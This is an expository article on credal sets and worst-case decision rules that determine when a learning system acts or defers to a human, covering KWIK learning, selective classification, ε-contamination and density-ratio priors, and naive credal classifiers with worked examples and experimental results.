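# Credal Sets and Worst-Case Rules for Deciding When a Learner Should Act or Defer

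## Acting or deferring when several hypotheses fit the data

A learning system sees a finite number of examples, and usually more than one hypothesis fits them. When these hypotheses agree about a new case, it makes no difference which is true. When they disagree, the learner can pick an answer and act on it, or it can defer to a human, a mentor or a demonstrator. *Deferral* is usually called abstention when the learner is a classifier. Credal sets offer one way to choose between acting and deferring. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. A learner that uses one judges each action by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set. This method falls between two simpler rules, one that acts only when all the hypotheses that fit the data agree, and one that takes a weighted vote among them.

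*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an old parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learns to sort pictures by brightness. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers for an American tank photographed in the sun. Ideally, the system would stop and ask when given such a picture. A talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), gives a simpler example: a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs has no way to determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

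### Acting only when every hypothesis agrees

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. If the hypotheses are deterministic, meaning that each gives every input a definite label, the version space contains those that have labeled every example correctly so far. The *unanimity rule* is to act only if the action is acceptable under every hypothesis in the version space.

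*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework in which a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". The environment picks a target function from a class H. The learner knows H but not which function was picked. Inputs then arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order for the learner, and for each one the learner either answers or defers. The run fails if any answer differs from the truth by more than a tolerance ε, and the probability of a failed run may not exceed δ. After deferring, the learner observes the label, possibly with noise. It must also keep the number of deferrals below a bound.

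The enumeration algorithm applies the unanimity rule to a finite class H of deterministic hypotheses with noise-free labels. If all surviving hypotheses give a new input the same label, the algorithm outputs that label. Otherwise it defers, sees the true label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different one. Each deferral eliminates at least one hypothesis, because hypotheses that disagree cannot all be right. Disagreement ends once a single hypothesis remains, so the learner defers at most |H| − 1 times. Its answers are always right as long as H contains the true hypothesis, an assumption called *realizability*.

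Li and colleagues describe a bar with n regulars, one of whom starts fights and another of whom prevents them. The owner wants to predict from who is in tonight whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings. An owner who only memorised what happened with each group might have to say it on 1,024.

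The learner can act without first identifying the true hypothesis. In another example, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a graph, where the cost of each edge is the product of a known vector and an unknown weight vector w. The agent has seen that edge [1,1,1] costs 3 and edge [1,0,0] costs 1. By subtraction, every w that fits these observations gives [0,1,1] a cost of 2, so the agent can rely on that figure. But these vectors give different costs for [0,0,1], so the agent can't rely on any single figure for that edge. An agent that settled on the natural best fit, w = [1,1,1], would have kept taking a route that costs 13 and never discovered the one that costs 12.

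El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the same unanimity rule in an easier setting, where the examples and later test cases are independent draws from one distribution. This lets them discuss *coverage*, the share of cases on which the learner acts. They call learning perfect when the classifier is certain never to err on the cases it accepts, and they prove that no perfect learner has higher coverage than the unanimity rule. If another rule acted on a case where two surviving hypotheses disagree, it would contradict at least one of them. That hypothesis fits the data and so might be true, in which case the rule's error rate is above zero.

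### What unanimity costs

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener also show how much coverage the rule achieves. With m examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces |H| in the formula. With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the learner acts on at least 92.8% of cases and is right every time it acts. However, the bound depends on |H| itself, while the corresponding bound for an ordinary learner, which always answers and is sometimes wrong, depends only on the logarithm of |H|. For a million hypotheses, the formula requires nearly seven million examples to guarantee 90% coverage, while an ordinary learner needs fewer than 200 to get its error rate below 10%. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct cases that match the coverage bound up to a constant factor, so the large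 requirement isn't just the result of a loose bound.

In infinite classes, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with a simple infinite class, straight lines in the plane. The data lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line runs between them. After any finite number of examples, the region that all surviving lines put on the right-hand side lies inside a polygon whose corners are on the right-hand arc. The polygon touches the arc only at isolated points, which have probability zero, and the same is true on the left. So coverage is exactly zero however many examples the learner sees, even though almost any line that fits the data would classify nearly every new point correctly. This is a worst case, and they obtain a useful coverage guarantee for the same class when the points come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions instead.

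The order of the inputs can be similarly harmful in the framework of Li and colleagues. In an example from *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), each hypothesis labels exactly one string of n bits as positive. A learner that has to be sure may need 2^n − 1 examples, which is more than a million for strings of 20 bits. A learner that always guesses "negative" makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals the positive string. More generally, *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives the standard argument for majority voting among N deterministic hypotheses with two possible labels. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses are eliminated, so there are at most log₂ N mistakes. With a million hypotheses, majority voting makes fewer than 20 mistakes, while a learner that defers until it is sure may defer 999,999 times.

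Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the bound on a learner's deferrals. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an earlier algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues that makes at most k mistakes and at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) deferrals, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the bound is a million deferrals if no mistakes are allowed, 2,000 if one is allowed, and 300 if two are. Whether to allow mistakes depends on how harmful they are. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes knows-what-it-knows learning as, in effect, the case in which a mistake carries an infinite loss and a deferral only a finite one, though few real decisions are quite like that.

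### When no hypothesis is ever ruled out

All of these bounds need hypotheses that an observation can refute outright. Many interesting hypotheses are stochastic, meaning that they give each possible observation a probability. If every hypothesis gives every observation a probability above zero, no finite run of data can rule any of them out, so the version space never shrinks.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time, and an action is worth taking only if the rate is 90%. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data favour the biased coin by a factor of more than 10^159. But a fair coin could still have produced them, so it stays in the version space, and a learner that follows the unanimity rule will keep deferring however many tosses it sees.

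For noisy observations, Li and colleagues replace elimination with statistics. To estimate a coin's bias to within ε, their learner defers for (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses and then reports the average. With ε and δ both at 0.05, it defers for 738 tosses. To choose between two rival predictors, it adds up each one's squared error over the trials on which they disagreed, and drops the one with the larger total once there have been enough trials that the better predictor is unlikely to have done worse by chance. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) describes a related Bayesian method, which gives K hypotheses equal initial weights and defers until an estimate of its own prediction error falls below ε.

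These methods let the learner stop deferring, but they introduce a small chance of dropping the true hypothesis. The learner replaces the version space with a *plausible set*, which contains the hypotheses whose likelihood or posterior weight passes a threshold. Somebody has to decide how small the chance of error should be and set the threshold accordingly, which brings back some of the judgement that requiring unanimity had seemed to avoid.

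Realizability, the assumption that H contains the truth, is harder to relax. When it fails, the surviving hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using the framework for highly capable systems. Another is that efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite ones and low-dimensional linear ones. They mention a variant that tolerates some failures of realizability, but the number of human labels it needs may be exponential in the dimension, even for linear hypotheses.

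### The posterior rule

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The *posterior rule* is to act if the expected result under this single posterior is good enough. The rule also works with noisy data. In the example above, the fair coin keeps some weight, but too little to affect the decision unless the prior overwhelmingly favored it.

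A numerical example helps to compare this with unanimity. Suppose an action has a payoff of +1 if it is safe and −9 if it is not, and deferring has a payoff of 0. If the probability of safety is p, acting has an expected payoff of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, so acting is at least as good as deferring when p is at least 0.9. Suppose also that the hypotheses are deterministic, and that those holding 99% of the posterior weight in the version space classify the action as safe and the rest classify it as unsafe.

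The learner acts under the posterior rule, where acting has an expected payoff of +0.90. It defers under the unanimity rule, and would still defer if the weight against acting were one in a billion.

Acting looks sensible if the 99% is reliable. The odds in favour of safety are 99 to 1, and acting is worthwhile when they exceed 9 to 1. A different prior that raised the weight of the dissenting hypotheses by a factor of more than 11, relative to the others, would reverse the decision. This is *prior dependence*, meaning that another reasonable prior would change the decision. A factor of 11 is not large. Some priors favour simplicity by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Under such a prior, a change of programming language that made the dissenting hypotheses four bits shorter relative to the rest would multiply their relative weight by 16, reducing the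 probability of safety to about 0.86 and the expected payoff of acting to about −0.39.

When hypotheses are deterministic, more data can rule some out but never change the relative weights of those that remain. Each remaining hypothesis gave the observed data a probability of one, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior is just the prior, restricted to the version space and rescaled. More data can change the relative weights of stochastic hypotheses that make different predictions about the data, because the likelihood ratio then grows until it outweighs any fixed factor. The ratio does not grow if the hypotheses make the same predictions about everything seen so far and differ only about the new case. For the tank classifier, a million more photographs from the same two days would not have changed the relative weights of "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" from those in the prior.

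The talk from MIRI suggests a condition that limits the damage. Let Q be the learner's prior and P the unknown "true" one, and assume that P gives no hypothesis more than k times the weight that Q gives it. Then a policy with an expected harm of L under Q has an expected harm of at most kL under P. This guarantee holds only on average over everything that might happen. Once the data have narrowed the version space, P can still put most of its weight on the dissenting hypotheses.

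### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

If several reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the learner could keep them all, in what the philosopher Isaac Levi called a *credal set*. Levi thought that declining to name a single probability can be a considered judgement, made because any exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee in which each member holds one probability function. When evidence arrives, members that gave it zero probability drop out, and the rest update by conditioning. The updated functions form the new state of belief.

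The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set (strictly, the infimum). The *lower probability* of an event is likewise its smallest probability under any of those distributions. The *worst-case rule* is to choose the action with the highest lower expectation. Statisticians call this rule Gamma-maximin, and economists call it maximin expected utility.

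An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrates the rule. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The credal set therefore fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3. A bet that pays 1 on red has a lower expectation of 1/3, and the same bet on blue has a lower expectation of 0, so the rule selects red. Between a bet on "not red" and a bet on "not blue", the rule selects "not red", because its lower expectation is 2/3 and that of "not blue" is 1/3. Many people in experiments make both of these choices, but no single probability distribution can justify them together, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires it to be less likely.

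Authors usually take a credal set to be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Including these mixtures does not change the worst-case expected value, because the expected value under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their expected values and so cannot be lower than the smaller of them. If the probability of safety is 0.95 under one distribution and 0.85 under another, it lies between those values under every mixture, and the minimum is still 0.85. The worst-case expectation over a set therefore equals the one over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

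Both earlier rules are special cases of the worst-case rule. If the credal set contains only the posterior, the lower expectation is the ordinary expectation and the worst-case rule is the posterior rule. If the set instead contains every distribution over a finite version space, it is the convex hull of the distributions that put all their weight on one hypothesis, so the lower expectation of acting is its expected value under the least favourable hypothesis. Acting is then worthwhile only if it is worthwhile under every hypothesis, which is the unanimity rule. In the running example, the lower probability of safety is 0 and the learner defers. The maximal set also has the unanimity rule's problem with noise. If the version space never shrinks, neither does the set, and one hypothesis under which acting is never worthwhile is enough to make the learner defer permanently.

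Credal sets of intermediate size give rules between the posterior rule and the unanimity rule. Adding distributions to a set can reduce an action's lower expectation but never raise it, while deferral has value 0 under every distribution, so enlarging the set can turn action into deferral but never the reverse. A learner whose credal set over the version space includes the posterior therefore defers whenever it would under the posterior rule and acts whenever it would under the unanimity rule. In the remaining cases, the decision depends on which other distributions the set contains. In the running example, the learner defers if even one of them gives the dissenting hypotheses more than 10% of the weight.

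## Widening one prior into a set of priors

One way to build a credal set is to start from a single prior and add the priors close to it. This is the usual method of robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger defines in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The prior is one of those inputs. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) point out in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* that prior knowledge doesn't determine a unique prior, so anyone who writes one down chooses some of its features arbitrarily. In a robust analysis, the analyst updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule and examines the resulting range of posteriors.

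In the running example, the learner acts under the worst-case rule when the lower probability of safety is at least 0.9, and the base prior p₀ leads to a posterior probability of 0.99. Two common definitions of "close" lead to very different conclusions about whether that posterior is high enough for the learner to act.

### Epsilon-contamination

An *ε-contamination* set contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)p₀ + εq, where q can be any distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in p₀ that the analyst considers possible. (This ε is unrelated to the error tolerance ε in the previous section.) The set contains only p₀ when ε = 0 and every distribution when ε = 1. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) cites a 1952 paper by Hodges and Lehmann for the idea, and Peter Huber used such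 sets in robust statistics in the 1970s.

Suppose the hypotheses are deterministic and the data leave a version space V, to which p₀ gave a total weight of v. Let a be the posterior probability of safety under p₀, here 0.99. The surviving hypotheses that classify the action as safe then had a base weight of av. For any prior in the set, the posterior probability of safety is the weight of these approving survivors divided by the weight of all survivors:

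P(safe | data) = ((1 − ε)av + ε·q(approving survivors)) / ((1 − ε)v + ε·q(V))

The least favourable q gives nothing to the approving survivors and all its weight to survivors that dissent. That makes the numerator as small as possible and the denominator as large as possible. One dissenting hypothesis is enough for this, and p₀ need not have given it any particular weight. The result is

lower probability of safety = a(1 − ε′), where ε′ = ε / ((1 − ε)v + ε)

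The formula for conditioning in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) gives the same value. The posteriors therefore form an ε-contamination set around the base posterior, but with ε′ in place of ε, and ε′ grows as v shrinks. With ε = 0.05, the learner's decision changes as follows:

| Base weight of the version space (v) | Effective contamination (ε′) | Lower probability of safety | Decision |
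|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | act |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 (just under) | defer |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.65 | defer |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.16 | defer |

The base posterior is 0.99 in every row, but the learner stops acting once v falls below 10ε/(1 − ε), about 0.53. It therefore becomes more cautious after the data have eliminated just under half of the base weight. This seems backwards, since the learner knows more in the last row than in the first.

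This happens because elimination affects the two parts of the prior differently. When v = 0.01, the data have cut the base part from 0.95 to 0.0095. The least favourable q puts all its probability on a hypothesis that survived, so its 0.05 is intact and now outweighs the base part by about five to one. In effect, the analyst picks q after seeing the data. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, discuss this practice of computing the worst prior for the observed data and argue that learning and robustness conflict to some degree. In their example, a strong constraint on the probability that the models give to the data makes the method robust but prevents it from learning. Relaxing the constraint allows learning but makes the posterior values brittle.

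As v approaches zero, ε′ approaches 1 and decisions based on the set approach those of the unanimity rule. This happens quickly in a large hypothesis class. If each of 20 labels halves the remaining base weight, v is about one in a million, and the learner can still act only if ε is below roughly one in ten million. With deterministic hypotheses, even a contamination of 5% soon makes the learner defer nearly as much as it would with no prior.

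Noisy data cause less trouble, as long as the dissenting hypotheses fit them badly. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time, with equal base weights and ε = 0.05. The least favourable prior gives the fair coin a weight of 0.525 instead of 0.5, a difference that is irrelevant after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. Hypotheses do harm when they explain the data about as well as any other but still dissent about the new case.

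Berger and Berliner also consider smaller sets, such as those that restrict q to symmetric distributions with a single peak. This restriction makes sense for a physical quantity, where nearby values should have similar weights. It is less useful for a list of classifiers or programs that has no natural order.

### Density-ratio classes

A *density-ratio class* limits the error in every prior weight instead. It contains every prior that the learner can produce by multiplying each hypothesis's base weight by a number between 1 and k, which can differ between hypotheses, and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The odds between any two hypotheses therefore differ from their base odds by a factor of at most k. *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRobertis and Hartigan, 1981) introduced the construction in a more general form, with separate lower and upper limits for each weight.

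Conditioning preserves this class. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the prior. If two priors differ in these odds by a factor of 10, their posteriors also differ by a factor of 10. The posteriors therefore form a density-ratio class around the base posterior with the same k. Priors that are close in this sense stay close but never get closer. Smith and Rigat (2008), in *Isoseparation and Robustness in Finite Parameter Bayesian Inference*, prove a general version of this result for any region where the likelihood is positive, and write that "prior separations endure regardless of what is observed".

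According to Wang and colleagues, Larry Wasserman proved in 1992 that only density-ratio classes keep their form under both updating and marginalisation (summing over parameters of no interest). The contamination sets above kept their form only because the hypotheses were deterministic. With noisy data, the effective contamination would vary with how well each hypothesis fits.

To find the lower probability of safety, multiply the weight of every dissenting hypothesis by k and leave the others alone:

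lower probability of safety = a / (a + k(1 − a))

With a = 0.99, this is 0.908 for k = 10 and 0.497 for k = 100. The lower expected payoff of acting is +0.08 in the first case, so the learner acts, and about −4.0 in the second, so it defers. In general, the learner acts when the posterior odds of safety under p₀ are at least 9k to 1. Here the odds are 99 to 1, so the learner acts only if k is at most 11.

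The formula does not contain v, so the lower probability at k = 10 is 0.908 whether the data have eliminated none of the base weight or all but a millionth of it, and there is no drift towards unanimity. This result depends on the two-sided limit on the odds. The one-sided condition in MIRI's talk gave no guarantee after conditioning, because it didn't limit how far the weight of the approving hypotheses could fall relative to the others.

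Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, found a related difference between the two kinds of set. *Dilation* occurs when an observation widens the range of probabilities for an event, whatever the result of the observation. Suppose each of two coin flips has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the credal set allows every possible dependence between them. The probability of heads on the second flip is 1/2 before the first flip, but ranges from 0 to 1 after it, whichever way the first coin landed. For a contamination set around a continuous distribution, some event dilates however small ε is. Among the standard neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution on an interval, only density-ratio classes never dilate.

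### How much deferral a factor of k costs

Because the required odds are 9k, a larger k requires little extra data when the data distinguish the hypotheses well. In the coin example with equal base weights, suppose acting yields +1 if the coin is biased and −9 if it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 1.8, and each tail divides them by 5. If nine tosses in ten land heads, every ten tosses multiply the odds by about 40. A learner with a single prior needs odds of 9 to 1, so ten tosses are enough. With k = 100, it needs 900 to 1 and can act after 20 tosses, when the odds are about 1,570 to 1. With k at roughly a million, 50 tosses are enough.

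The number of extra observations needed thus grows with the logarithm of k. DeRobertis and Hartigan prove a more general result for large samples. Under weak conditions, the range of posterior expectations is approximately the posterior mean plus or minus a fixed multiple of the posterior standard deviation. The multiple reflects the uncertainty about the prior. The standard deviation usually shrinks as the sample grows, so both ends of the range converge on the true value.

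For simplicity priors, which halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of description, k depends on how much description lengths can vary between languages. Suppose a change of language can lengthen or shorten any description by up to c bits. In the worst case, an approving hypothesis becomes c bits longer and a dissenting one c bits shorter, which reduces the odds of the approving hypothesis relative to the dissenting one by a factor of 2^(2c). Setting k = 2^(2c) therefore covers every such language, and acting requires posterior odds of at least 9 × 2^(2c).

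With c = 1, the requirement is 36 to 1, and the learner in the running example acts. With c = 2, it is 144 to 1, and the learner defers. With c = 10, it is more than nine million to 1, and with c = 100, it is a 62-digit number to 1. Enough coin tosses can meet even this last requirement. Each toss supplies about half a bit of evidence on average, so each extra bit of c requires about four more tosses, and c = 100 requires fewer than 400.

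These calculations don't help with hypotheses that agree about everything seen so far, such as "Soviet tank" and "bright picture". If the odds between them start below 9k, the learner defers on every picture where they disagree until it learns the label of one such picture.

The class is also wider than the problem requires. Its least favourable member simultaneously makes every hypothesis that counts against acting c bits shorter and every hypothesis that favours acting c bits longer. Perhaps no actual language does this. If so, the learner sometimes defers when every prior it had reason to consider would have let it act.

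Using a set of priors makes a decision to act more reliable, but the learner must now choose the set instead of a single prior. The boundary between acting and deferring still depends on the prior at the set's centre. When the learner acts at k = 10, every prior within a factor of 10 of p₀ supports the decision. But if its base prior had given the dissenting hypotheses twice the relative weight, the base odds would have been 49.5 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, below the required 90 to 1, and it would have deferred.

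### Deferring because no action is clearly best

Two well-known alternatives to the worst-case rule use the set of priors to rule out actions, and may leave more than one. *E-admissibility*, associated with Isaac Levi, keeps every action that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. *Maximality*, associated with the statistician Peter Walley, discards an action only if some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility when the set has one member.

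Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rules on a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. He lists six bets. Two of them fail under all three rules, and the other four are these:

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lower expectation | Has the highest expectation when the probability of heads is |
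|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | above 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | below 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | between 0.4 and 2/3 |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |

The worst-case rule, for which Troffaes cites Berger and the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, selects D. E-admissibility keeps A, B and C and rejects D, because D is not the best bet at any probability of heads. Maximality keeps all four, since no single bet beats D across the whole range. Troffaes thinks this may be too generous to D. A gambler who picks B with a probability of 20% and C with a probability of 80% expects 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, which is better than the certain 2.35 from D.

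E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options. In the running example with k = 10, acting has a positive expected payoff under every posterior in the set, so both rules permit only acting. With k = 100, the expected payoff of acting ranges from about −4.0 to almost +1, so acting is best under some posteriors and deferring is best under others. The worst-case rule selects deferral because its payoff of 0 is better than −4.0, while E-admissibility and maximality permit both options.

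This suggests that the learner could also ask for help whenever more than one action survives, because its beliefs then don't determine a choice. Deferral would no longer need a payoff of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of indecision from indifference. A small improvement to one of two equally good options is enough to decide between them, but it may not be enough if the options are incomparable. Adding 0.1 to the payoff of acting at k = 100 would still leave acting best under some posteriors and worse than deferring under others.

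Leaving out the payoff of deferral can lead to bad decisions, although it is convenient when nobody knows what a human's time is worth. Suppose a learner must choose between two roads, exactly one of which is open. The open road has a payoff of 10 and the blocked one a payoff of 0, and the probability that the left road is open lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Neither road is better under every distribution in the set, so a learner that defers whenever it can't rank its actions will ask a human. If asking always reveals the open road but reduces the payoff by 8, the learner ends up with 2. Either road has an expected payoff of at least 3 under every distribution in the set, so the learner would have done better, in expectation, to pick one at random. Under the worst-case rule, the learner compares 3 with 2 and takes a road. Maximality and E-admissibility would also rule out asking if it were included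 among the actions with its payoff of 2.

The worst-case rule also has drawbacks. Troffaes points out that under E-admissibility and maximality, shrinking the credal set never increases the number of permitted actions, so that number gives some indication of how much the remaining uncertainty matters. The worst-case rule usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance, and its choice alone doesn't show whether another reasonable prior would have favoured a different action. Troffaes also cites an argument by Seidenfeld against using the rule in sequential problems, where one decision leads to another. For a single choice between acting and deferring at a known cost, though, the worst-case rule has the advantage of using that cost.

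### Is the width of the set arbitrary?

Someone who doubts that 0.99 is the right posterior probability may reasonably ask why k should be 10. The learner in the running example acts at k = 10 but defers at k = 12. If the evidence doesn't determine the prior, it is hard to see how it could determine the exact distance at which other priors stop being reasonable. The same goes for ε. The objection is that robust analysis replaces one arbitrary number with another that people have even less experience judging.

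One reply is to leave the width open and report where the decision changes, which is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis. In the running example, the decision to act survives any error in the prior odds up to a factor of 11. With base odds of a billion to one, it would survive a factor of about 110 million. Readers can use these figures without accepting a particular k, and two people with different priors can each check whether their own falls within the range. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for an analyst who has a precise prior but no expert knowledge, who would set limits that represent reasonable changes to the prior and then examine what happens to those limits in the posterior. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, also use a neighbourhood of a benchmark prior, both for sensitivity analysis and for worst-case decisions after updating.

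For ε-contamination, the level of contamination at which the decision changes depends on the data. It is about 9% when v = 1 and about 0.1% when v = 0.01. An analyst who reported only the first figure would greatly overstate how robust the later decision was.

The width can also come from an expert. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure in which the expert gives ranges of plausible values, such as the lowest and highest figures they would accept for a median. The procedure then fits the smallest density-ratio class consistent with those ranges, so a less certain expert gets a wider class. This works reasonably well for a single quantity but becomes much harder with many parameters, and it's unclear how anyone would give such ranges for a large space of programs.

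How satisfying these replies are depends partly on what the set represents. Wasserman and Seidenfeld, following Levi, distinguish imprecise probabilities from indeterminate ones. If the probabilities are imprecise, the set is an incomplete description of a single ideal prior, and more careful questioning should narrow it. Further questioning would not narrow an indeterminate set, because it is already a complete description of what the learner believes.

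Sensitivity analysis suits a statistician who can hand the result to someone else to make the decision. A learner that runs on its own needs a cutoff to turn "the decision survives a factor of 11" into acting or deferring. Its designers can at least base that cutoff on how much harm a mistake would do, for example by requiring a factor of a million before an irreversible action. They then have to accept that the learner will keep deferring wherever the available data can't provide that much evidence.

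## Classifiers that abstain when the answer depends on the prior

In the early 2000s, researchers at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Switzerland, began building classifiers that use a set of priors, and later tested them on dozens of standard data sets. Such a classifier returns a single class if that class is the most probable under every prior in the set. Otherwise the case is *prior-dependent*, and the classifier returns several classes and leaves the choice among them to someone else. The experiments show how often an ordinary Bayesian classifier's answer depends on its prior, and how reliable those prior-dependent answers are.

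### Turning counts into intervals

Suppose a classifier has seen N cases, n_i of them in class i, and must predict the class of the next case from these counts alone. A standard Bayesian method, which uses a Dirichlet prior, treats the prior as s imaginary cases added to the real ones. If a fraction t_i of the imaginary cases belong to class i, then

P(next case is in class i) = (n_i + s·t_i) / (N + s)

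An analyst who knows nothing about the classes usually gives them equal prior probabilities. *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) argues that such "non-informative" priors represent ignorance poorly, because the classifier's answer can still depend on them when there are few data.

Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* of 1996 keeps s fixed but allows any fractions that sum to one. The probability of class i then lies between

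n_i / (N + s) and (n_i + s) / (N + s)

Before any data arrive, this interval runs from 0 to 1. After N cases, its width is s/(N + s). Walley argued for choosing s between 1 and 2.

With s = 2 and counts of 7 and 3, the probability of the first class lies between 0.58 and 0.75. The first class is more probable under every prior in the set, so the classifier returns it alone. With counts of 6 and 5, the probability lies between 0.46 and 0.62. The first class is more probable under some priors and the second under others, so the classifier returns both. In general, the classifier returns one of two classes alone if that class leads by more than s cases. For s = 2, a lead of three is enough, whether the counts are 4 and 1 or 5,003 and 5,000.

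The model's results still depend on s, the strength of the prior, though no longer on the prior fractions. Someone with good reason to use a prior worth 20 imaginary cases, 18 of them in the second class, would still favour the second class after observing 7 cases in the first class and 3 in the second. But s needs some limit, because priors of unlimited strength would keep the interval wide however much data arrived, a problem discussed in the next section.

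### The naive credal classifier

Most classifiers also use features of each case, such as a patient's symptoms. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class. It scores a class by multiplying the frequency of the class by the frequency, within that class, of each of the new case's feature values. Marco Zaffalon extended this method to sets of priors in a 2002 paper on the *naive credal classifier*, and Corani and Zaffalon later improved how it handles missing data.

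The classifier starts from every prior that carries the weight of s imaginary cases, divided in any proportions among classes and feature values, and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. One class *dominates* another if it is more probable under every posterior. The classifier returns every class that no other class dominates. This is the maximality rule from the previous section, with a utility of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

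For each pair of classes, the classifier needs to check only the least favourable of the infinitely many priors. It finds the prior that minimises the ratio of the first class's posterior probability to the second's, and the first class dominates if this minimum is above 1. Corani and Zaffalon reduce the problem to a search over one number, the share of the imaginary cases that belong to the second class.

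An invented example shows how this works. Of 20 past patients, 12 had flu and 8 had a cold:

| Symptom | Flu (12 patients) | Cold (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 9 | 2 |
| Cough | 8 | 4 |

A new patient has a fever and a cough. The raw frequencies give flu a score of 12/20 × 9/12 × 8/12 = 0.30 and a cold a score of 8/20 × 2/8 × 4/8 = 0.05, so flu leads by 6 to 1. With s = 2, the prior least favourable to flu adds two imaginary cold patients who have a fever and a cough. Flu still leads by 2.5 to 1, so the classifier returns flu alone.

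Another patient has a cough but no fever, and a cold leads flu by only 0.15 to 0.10. Adding two imaginary flu patients with the same symptoms would put flu ahead, by about 0.16 to 0.14. The classifier therefore returns both diagnoses, whereas naive Bayes would return only "cold".

The method is very sensitive to feature values that have never occurred with a class. Suppose a patient has a rash and none of the 12 flu patients had one. Some priors in the set make the probability of a rash among flu patients arbitrarily close to zero, so flu can't dominate a cold, even if a dozen other symptoms point strongly to flu. Naive Bayes avoids this because its usual prior adds an imaginary case for every feature value.

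### How reliable are the prior-dependent answers?

Corani and Zaffalon tested the classifier with s = 1 on 18 data sets from a public repository. They deleted 5% of the feature values at random, trained the classifier on half of each data set and tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average and four of the individual results. Coverage is the share of cases for which the credal classifier returned a single class. The last two columns give the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes, which always answers.

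| Data set | Classes | Coverage | Naive Bayes accuracy on covered cases | Naive Bayes accuracy on prior-dependent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 6 | 52.1% | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Spect | 2 | 90.8% | 79.3% | 44% |
| Letter | 26 | 91.6% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| Spambase | 2 | 99.5% | 89.4% | 31% |
| Average of all 18 | | 91.1% | 83.2% | 48.4% |

Naive Bayes was less accurate on the prior-dependent cases than on the others in every data set. Its overall accuracy of 80.5% barely reflects this difference, because fewer than one case in ten was prior-dependent. When the credal classifier returned several classes, the set contained the right one 84.0% of the time. These sets had 2.6 classes on average, out of an average of 8.8 (both figures leave out the two-class data sets, where a set of two is always right).

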